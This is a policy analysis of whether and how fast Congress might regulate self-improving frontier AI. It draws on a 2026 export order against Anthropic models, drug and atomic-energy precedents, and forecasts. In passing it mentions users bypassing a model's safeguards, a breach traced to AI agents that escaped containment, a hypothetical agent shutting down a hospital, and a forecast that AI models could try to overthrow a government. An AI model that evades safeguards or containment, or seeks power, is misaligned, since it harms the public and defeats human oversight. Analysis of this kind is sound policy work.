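In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that the government can quickly apply an existing power to AI. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that Fable had gone on general release that week and that Amazon had told the government users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic said other public models had similar weaknesses. It disabled Fable and Mythos for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality.

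The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce doesn't have to publish such letters or invite comments, and the export-control statute exempts its decisions from most ordinary court review. Commerce let selected organisations back onto Mythos in late June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

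National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It may not be a reliable precedent. Export law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether it also covers using a model. Anthropic complied, so no court settled the question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that orders issued privately leave the industry and the public unable to tell what threat the government is addressing.

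The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected internal use. But American staff could still have used the models to build a successor. Such an order would also have less effect as AI took over more of the research, because a laboratory would depend less on the foreign researchers it had to exclude.

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive their customers, and its past settlements have required companies to delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. It can also order companies to file special reports without first accusing them of wrongdoing, much as NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. The FTC could use this power to ask every frontier developer for the figures that the Whitesides–Harrigan bill would collect.

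The FTC would have trouble acting on the answers. To stop a practice as unfair, it has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It would be hard to show that doubling the pace of research inside a laboratory does this. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act.

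A president can also withdraw requirements that a predecessor imposed under an older law. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure military supplies, to make developers report large training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A short statute permanently allowing the Commerce Department to require reports from frontier developers would be harder to undo, and Congress could pass it without settling the disputes over liability and state law that stopped the self-driving car bills.

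## Precedent: atomic energy, medicines and privacy after a shock

Regulators could pause trading after the flash crash because they already had the power to do so. When no agency has the power to act, Congress has to create it. Congress did this within a year of a shock three times in the twentieth century, for medicines in 1938 and 1962 and for atomic energy in 1946. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible harm or near miss that moves a problem up the political agenda.

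Scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007). The claim is easy to overstate, because people remember the disasters that led to laws better than the ones that didn't. For example, two privacy scandals in 2017 and 2018 led to hearings but no general privacy law.

| Shock | Bill beforehand | Outcome | Time from shock |
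|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | In Congress since June 1933 | Signed June 1938 | 8 months |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | War Department draft, not yet in Congress | Signed August 1946 | 12 months |
| Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | In Congress since April 1961 | Signed October 1962 | 3 months |
| Equifax breach, September 2017 | Several, none close to passing | No general privacy law | More than 9 years |

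### Atomic energy: a national law but no treaty

The first atomic energy bill, May–Johnson, reached Congress in October 1945 with the Army's backing. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected that the bill would keep research under military control. They also disliked its penalties for security violations, which, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. President Harry Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute that would create a civilian commission.

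In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman urged Congress to act "with utmost speed". General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted a larger military role and persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946. The House wanted a military member on the commission itself but dropped the demand in the final negotiations, Time reported.

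The bill changed after a second shock, the news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. McMahon's first version had promised free exchange of basic scientific information, but the final act imposed strict secrecy and allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to harm the United States. The scientists who had objected to ten-year prison terms got civilian control, but also much harsher penalties.

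Congress could move this quickly partly because the government already owned the technology. No large private industry stood to lose its business, and the main dispute was over which officials should be in charge. Congress also acknowledged in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) that "unknown factors are involved". It rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies own reactors.

The international plan failed. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control the most dangerous atomic activities and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Unlike the national law, which needed a majority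 in each chamber and a willing president, the plan needed the consent of a rival that was trying to catch up.

The national law may even have made cooperation harder, because it ended most sharing of atomic information with Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the bomb. A national AI law with strict secrecy rules could similarly hinder the inspections that a treaty with China would need.

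### The elixir deaths and the 1938 drug law

On 12 June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, who helped draft the bill, describes the next five years as a campaign of attrition. Manufacturers expected some law to pass and tried to keep it narrow. Most newspapers ignored the bill or opposed it, largely because they feared losing advertising. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. The House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising.

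In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new medicine for infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers counts at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90, while *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) gives more than 100. The FDA had no power to seize a drug merely because it was lethal. It recovered nearly all the stock on the ground that it was mislabelled, since an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

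Cavers points out that the pending bill might not have prevented the deaths either, because it mainly let officials act after a dangerous drug went on sale. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore each wrote a provision requiring manufacturers to send the government safety evidence before selling a new drug, and allowing officials to refuse permission. If officials did not object within 60 days, which they could extend to as many as 180, the company could start selling.

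This was a large change. Cavers thought that a more ambitious bill, such as one with a general licensing system, would have had no chance in Congress. After the deaths, the Senate passed Copeland's provision without debate. The final law used Chapman's similar text, which took effect as soon as President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill. Most of the act took effect a year later.

The tragedy helped the rest of the bill much less. In March 1938, about five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising with the FTC, whose usual penalty was an order to stop. Apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residues, persuaded the House to add a clause that made new regulations easier to block in court. The Agriculture Department said the old law would be better than the bill with that clause, and negotiators weakened the clause at the last minute.

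The deaths probably brought the law forward by months, perhaps a year or two. Their effect on its text is much clearer, because the new-drug provision would almost certainly not have been in it without them. Historians often say that the deaths pushed the bill through Congress. A speaker quoted in FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* agrees, and also credits the women's groups that campaigned for it. Cavers' account suggests a smaller effect. He saw little reason to doubt that some law would pass, and five months after it did, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

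### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. High prices were his main concern, and the bill he introduced in April 1961 would have made companies license patented drugs to competitors after three years. By the summer of 1962 other senators had removed that provision and weakened much of the rest.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026). Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates more than ten thousand cases worldwide. In the United States, WETA counts 17 cases, while Hooper and Henderson's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (2024)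 counts 12.

The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress then restored much of the bill's strength and passed it unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. It also tightened control over experimental drugs and required companies to report harmful reactions, according to an FDA history.

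The 1938 law let officials exempt drugs that experts were testing, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in a nominal trial with almost no supervision. The rules on experimental drugs closed this gap, but only after 24 years and a second disaster. If AI companies needed a licence only for public release, a similar gap would remain.

The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The FDA was already considering effectiveness when it judged the safety of some drugs, as its commissioner explained in testimony quoted by the Cato Institute. The requirement became law because it was in a bill that Congress suddenly wanted to pass. The bill still left out Kefauver's patent proposal, which would have cost the industry far more.

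### Why privacy scandals produced no general law

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal data, including Social Security numbers, on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Six months later, newspapers reported that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Congress questioned Equifax's former chief executive and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg at televised hearings.

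Congress did not set general rules on how companies may collect and use personal data, but some narrower measures followed. In 2018 Congress let people freeze their credit files for free, which helps prevent identity theft, and California passed a broad privacy law. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

Two disputes have stopped the main bills since then. A bipartisan bill in 2022 lost momentum because California lawmakers did not want it to override their state's law and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted a stronger right for individuals to sue, according to Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026). A revised bill that Cantwell co-sponsored in 2024 passed a House subcommittee but not the full committee.

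House Republicans introduced their own bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026 without consulting the committee's Democrats. It would override state privacy laws and give individuals no right to sue. Officials would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before taking action (Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Null's *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (2026) argues that a privacy law is only as effective as its enforcement, which is also industry's main worry. At a House hearing in June, supporters called the bill a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers (Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*).

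By September, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) had counted 49 federal privacy bills. Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy bill since.

The kind of harm probably matters as much as these disputes. The Equifax breach affected nearly half the country, but most victims had no measurable loss, and those whose identities were later stolen could rarely prove that the data came from Equifax. A parent whose child died after taking the elixir knew what had caused the death. Privacy rules have advanced faster when tied to harm that people can picture. In June, for example, House negotiators put privacy and data-broker provisions into a children's online safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

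### How the AI incidents of 2026 compare

The Hugging Face breach looks more like the Equifax breach than the sulfanilamide elixir disaster. It injured nobody, and companies bore most of the cost. That may explain why it caused much alarm and attracted new sponsors but didn't lead to a vote on a frontier safety bill. A worse incident could change this even if its victims lived outside the United States, as nearly all of thalidomide's did.

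The cause was fairly clear, because investigators traced the breach to OpenAI's agents. But the breach was a failure of containment, so it supports incident reports and kill switches better than it supports limits on AI R&D automation.

Congress has bills ready, but they are less advanced than the food and drug bill was in 1937, when it had already passed the Senate twice. None of the main frontier safety bills has cleared a committee, and they face the same dispute over preemption that helped stop the privacy bills. Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and her record on privacy suggests she will hold out for enforcement she considers strong enough.

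The largest difference is the president's attitude. Truman pressed for an atomic energy law, Roosevelt had asked Congress for a drug law in 1935, and Kennedy was glad to sign the 1962 amendments. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI, but a bad enough shock could unite Congress as it did in 1962, when the vote was unanimous, and Congress could then override a veto.

### Would a further shock bring good rules?

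*Certified Safe* (2024), a paper proposing that frontier AI systems need government approval, compares the present to the quiet period before Elixir Sulfanilamide killed patients in 1937. On this view, a disaster would give Congress the will to regulate properly. The 1938 drug law supports this view, since legislators wrote its new-drug provision within months of the deaths, and 22 years later Frances Kelsey of the FDA used it to keep thalidomide off the American market.

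Hooper and Henderson draw the opposite lesson from thalidomide, arguing that myths about the FDA's role led it to obstruct many beneficial drugs for decades. They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness was an odd response to a drug that worked. But the requirement wasn't necessarily a mistake, because patients suffer when they take a useless drug in place of a good one. Delay also harms patients, and legislators tend to overlook this after a disaster because nobody can identify the people a delayed drug would have saved.

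The bigger risk for AI is probably a strong rule that addresses the wrong problem. Congress strengthened the parts of the 1938 bill that dealt with the deaths, and in 1962 it passed the parts of Kefauver's bill that were not too costly for the industry. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, Congress might restrict the biology information that models can give the public but leave companies free to automate their own research. If an AI agent shut down a hospital, Congress might pass the Kill Switch Act. Either law could be worth having, but neither would show the government how fast a laboratory's models were improving.

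Sponsors who care about self-improvement therefore have good reason to address it in their bills now, while there is time to argue about definitions. A duty to report how much research AI does without human review would be much easier to keep in a bill that Congress was rushing to pass than to add at the last minute. Sponsors should also require Congress to review the law within two or three years. Congress took eight years to revise the 1946 act and 24 to close the gap in the 1938 act, and AI companies could automate most of their research in far less time.

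## How often and how fast comparable rules pass

Regulators have issued rules on new technologies within weeks when they already had the power to do so. When a new law was needed, legislators took between ten months and five years to pass it, and several attempts produced no law.

| Case | First alarm | First proposal | Adopted | In force | Trigger | Industry or other parties | Who could block it | Weakened or left out |
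|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | By 1933 | June 1933 | June 1938 | 1938–39 | Elixir deaths, 1937 | Wanted it narrow | Either chamber, president | Control of advertising |
| US atomic energy law | August 1945 | October 1945 | August 1946 | 1946–47 | Hiroshima | Hardly existed | Either chamber, president | Free exchange of research |
| US drug amendments | 1959 | April 1961 | October 1962 | 1962–63 | Thalidomide, 1962 | Opposed parts | Either chamber, president | Patent licensing |
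| US recombinant DNA rules | 1974 | 1975 | Guidelines 1976, no statute | 1976 | Scientists' own warning | Scientists resisted strict bills | NIH for guidelines, Congress for a statute | Private companies |
| US pathogen research limits | 2011 | 2014 | 2014, replaced 2026 | 2014 | Bird flu experiments | Scientists divided | White House | Private laboratories |
| US trading pauses | May 2010 | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | Flash crash | Exchanges wrote them | SEC | Nothing major |
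| Regulation AT | 2010 | December 2015 | Never | – | None recent | Opposed | Majority of commissioners | Source-code access, then everything |
| US self-driving car law | 2018 | July 2017 | Never | – | None | In favour | A few senators | – |
| US privacy law | By 2017 | Before 2017 | Never | – | Equifax, Cambridge Analytica | Wanted state laws overridden | Either chamber, president | – |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 2022 | April 2021 (whole Act) | May 2024 | August 2025 | ChatGPT | Lobbied for voluntary codes | Four countries with 35% of population | Detail moved to a code |
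| China's generative AI rules | 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | ChatGPT | Commented on a draft | Regulators, party leaders | Unreleased models |
| California frontier AI law | 2023 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | Opposed, then divided | Governor | Shutdown duty, release ban, audits |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | By 2013 | Talks from 2014 | Never | – | None | Military powers opposed | Any of 128 states | – |

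In the five rows where a legislature passed a law, the median time from first proposal to adoption was 19 months. At that pace, counting from its June 2026 draft, the FRONTIER Act would be adopted in January 2028. This comparison is generous because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

### What the quick cases have in common

Regulators already had the power to introduce the trading pauses and China's rules, which helps explain why these were the two fastest in the table. But Regulation AT was not adopted even though its regulator already had the power to issue it, and Congress acted quickly in 1946 without relying on existing powers.

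Both drug laws passed after a medicine hurt people and while a bill was already in Congress. But a scandal and ready bills did not lead to a general privacy law, and California adopted SB 53 without any disaster.

Industry support helped get the trading pauses adopted but has not been enough to pass the self-driving car bills. Rules also pass more easily when few people can block them, but Britain's government never introduced its frontier AI bill despite having a large majority.

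Most of the rules that passed were weakened first. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, found that the most demanding state AI bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The FRONTIER Act may already be getting weaker. In June an aide to Lori Trahan told Transformer, for its article *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that the bill would make companies do whatever their assessor judged necessary. The July text left that question to later Commerce Department rules. The clearest exceptions are the two drug laws, whose safety provisions became stronger after people were hurt.

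The table is biased towards well-known cases, so it probably overstates how often public alarm leads to rules. The starting dates are also debatable. The EU's duties took 37 months from the original proposal, but only 11 from the European Parliament's vote to add them. SB 53 took 19 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047, but under nine from its own introduction. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of a disaster, an already drafted bill, industry support and the number of people who could block a rule.

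### Base rates in Congress

Few bills introduced in Congress become law. By the end of April 2024, Congress had enacted 46 of the 12,354 bills introduced since January 2023, or 0.37%, according to a count by the software firm Quorum in HuffPost's *Less Than 1% Of Bills Introduced This Congress Have Become Laws*. That Congress still had eight months left, and many bills pass near the end. The average was 3.6% for the ten Congresses before 2019, according to Gigafact, and 5.8% over 26 Congresses, according to a letter to The Washington Times that used data from the bill-tracking site GovTrack. If nothing else is known about a bill, 1% to 5% is a fair starting estimate of its chance of becoming law.

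Bills that clear committee are much more likely to become law. According to GovTrack, about 11% of bills from 2011–2013 got past committee and about 3% became law, so roughly one in four bills that cleared committee became law. None of the main frontier safety bills has cleared committee.

These counts miss bills that Congress enacts inside larger ones. Steptoe's August tracker listed the SAFE BOTs Act, which would make chatbots tell children that they are not people, only as "introduced", although the House had passed its provisions in the June package on children's online safety. The counts will also treat the AI OVERWATCH Act as a failure if Congress enacts it in the defence bill. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson traced such "hitchhiker" bills and found that counting them makes Congress look considerably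 more productive.

Steptoe's tracker listed only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The victims of this crime were easy to identify, and the law did not restrict how companies build models.

The Senate can stop a bill that has wide support in the House. The CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, then failed a Senate procedural vote by 49 to 50 in September 2026 (Frances, 2026, *Midterm Polymarket Odds*). Vetoes are even harder to overcome. Congress has overridden about 7% of the vetoes it could vote on since 1789, and one of the ten in Trump's first term. These figures make overriding a veto of a popular bill look harder than it is, because presidents often sign a bill when they expect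 to lose the override vote.

### Research on policy timing

The standard account of timing is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which argues that a "policy window" opens when people recognise a problem, specialists have worked out a proposal, and the politics are favourable. The window usually closes quickly. In September 2026, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals, but the president was hostile and the House was about to leave for the election campaign. Kingdon's theory explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, since it is easy to find all three conditions after a bill has passed.

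In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster does more to change policy when an organised group is ready to use it. A group of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake safety measures, while no comparable group existed for hurricanes.

One of his cases is particularly relevant to the FRONTIER Act. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for oil spills, including whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states impose stricter rules. A shock can therefore end a dispute over preemption, though perhaps against the industry's wishes.

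Other researchers have studied technologies that people chose not to develop. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because a technology nobody builds leaves little evidence. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, gives examples including human cloning, geoengineering and much of nuclear power.

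A table of laws leaves out other things that can hold a technology back, such as funding decisions, professional norms and public disapproval. But examples such as human cloning and nuclear power are weaker evidence about frontier AI, which already earns its developers a lot of money. Human cloning never had a large industry behind it, and high costs explain much of nuclear power's slow growth.

### What forecasters expect

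No major forecasting platform appears to have a question on whether Congress will regulate self-improving AI. The closest question on Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' estimates, is whether "a federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" will come before 20 January 2029. An executive order would count, so Trump could make the answer yes without Congress. The estimate was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). A question page by the user sandman (2025) showed it at 25% that October. Both figures predate the Hugging Face breach and the midterms.

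In late July 2026, 820 forecasters put the chance that the U.S. would enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order that year at 21%, according to Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Under the criteria reproduced in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, any new safety requirement on a private AI company would count, even a duty to report incidents. By early December, no statute or executive order seems to have met these criteria.

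Forecasts for stricter rules differ. In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 72 forecasters in November 2025 gave a 10% chance that the government would have "formal veto power on the deployment of frontier AI" before 2028. Three months later, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed a market at 49% on "Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models by 2028?" A licence requirement for development would give officials at least as much control as a veto on deployment, so the two estimates are unlikely to both be right. Manifold uses play money, and a few traders can move the price in a small market a lot.

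In March, prices on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, implied a 32% chance that AI regulation would become law in 2026. But the rules in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* count only particular restrictions on language-model products, such as forbidding their creation, limiting their training or preventing certain uses. They might count a ban on some chatbots for children but not a law requiring audits.

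Forecasts of AI legislation can be too optimistic. Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, bet $800 against $400 that Congress would pass major AI legislation before 2025, which makes sense only if he thought the chance was above two-thirds. No broad AI law passed by then. Prediction markets can miss too. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* notes that traders gave Flávio Bolsonaro about an 80% chance of winning Brazil's presidential election shortly before he lost. That miss alone is weak evidence against the markets, since a candidate with an 80% chance should lose one time in five.

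Lawyers who advise companies are also cautious. Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), written just after the midterms, predicts hearings and targeted measures, but says comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident. It gives the best odds to measures on children's online safety and chip export controls.

### An illustrative estimate for January 2029

The estimate below covers federal statutes enacted before the next Congress ends on 3 January 2029. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

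1. Leaders in both chambers agree on a text and bring it to a vote, alone or in a larger bill.
2. The text passes the House and gets 60 votes in the Senate.
3. The president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto.

Every input is a judgement, so the comparison between rules is more useful than any single figure.

| Rule | No further shock | Result | After a further shock | Result | With a 40% chance of a shock |
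|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring duty | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.65 | 37% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 | 69% | 49% |
| Audit duty | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 12% | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.65 | 39% | 23% |
| Emergency-order power | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 | 11% | 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 51% | 27% |
| Ban | 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.05 | Under 0.1% | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 2% | 1% |

A monitoring duty scores highest because it costs companies little and would fit in a defence bill. Wiblin sees unclear signs that supermajorities in Congress might also accept mandatory incident reporting and kill switches. Audits score lower mainly because of the dispute over state laws. A shock would raise the score of an emergency power the most, since Congress would want a way to stop the next one, and Trump may prefer a law that gives his officials discretion.

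The result depends heavily on whether Trump would veto the bills. If he signed nine in ten of those that reached him, the chances without a further shock would rise to 51% for monitoring, 27% for audits, 23% for emergency orders and about 1% for a ban. If he opposed all of them, sponsors would need an override or a must-pass bill he could not easily refuse. If the third probability then fell to 0.4 for monitoring and 0.15 for audits and emergency orders, the chances would be about 23% for monitoring, 5% for audits and 4% for emergency orders.

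The chance of a shock matters just as much. Raising it from 40% to 70% gives estimates of 59% for monitoring, 31% for audits and 39% for emergency orders. The estimate for a ban stays near 1%, which could be too low. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after a severe incident, when the public might want to punish AI companies and the legislators involved would know less about the subject.

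A shock might also lead to action without a statute. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security company Gladstone AI, say they expect an "AI Chernobyl", an incident with a death toll, to bring Trump and Xi into direct talks. They consider a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. If the two leaders agreed on a pause, members of Congress might feel less pressure to legislate, as they did after NIH issued its DNA guidelines.

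Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a law look too unlikely. If a bill won 60 Senate votes, the political climate would probably have changed before it reached Trump, so a forecaster who imagines him in today's climate can easily set the probability of his signing it too low. Conditional forecasts are hard in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

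### Could a law arrive before AI automates AI research?

Forecast dates for automated AI research have moved earlier since METR's November report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the new forecasts, thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI R&D in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and were still not close to full automation by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety work at CAISSI, expects much faster progress within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says a swarm of AI models that nobody controls could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

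These are informed opinions from people who were already worried, but sceptical forecasts about AI have been unreliable lately. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

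At the table's median pace, the FRONTIER Act would become law in January 2028. If developers automate their research in 2027, the law would come too late to affect how they do it. If they do so at the end of 2028, the government would have about eleven months to prepare. That might be enough time to start collecting figures and to have an emergency power ready, since that power needs no licensed assessors. It would not be enough for the outside assessments, the first of which might not be due until early 2030 under the July bill's timetable.

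Congress can ask for information much sooner. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection, according to Legal 500. A company can decline such a request, at least until a committee issues a subpoena. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and monitoring their actions. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) names its sponsors as Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Guidelines could come out faster than binding rules, but developers could ignore the guidelines.

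The dispute over state laws may be the hardest part to settle quickly. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that the United States has only ever divided authority over an important new technology gradually, over years, and that Congress should override narrow categories of state law as problems appear. If that is right, sponsors who insist on a complete settlement in their first bill are likely to run out of time. A law that required reports and left state rules alone could pass first. Transformer reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht favors a different compromise. He thinks the June draft was worth accepting, even with preemption, because it would have started building the federal capacity that any later rule will need.
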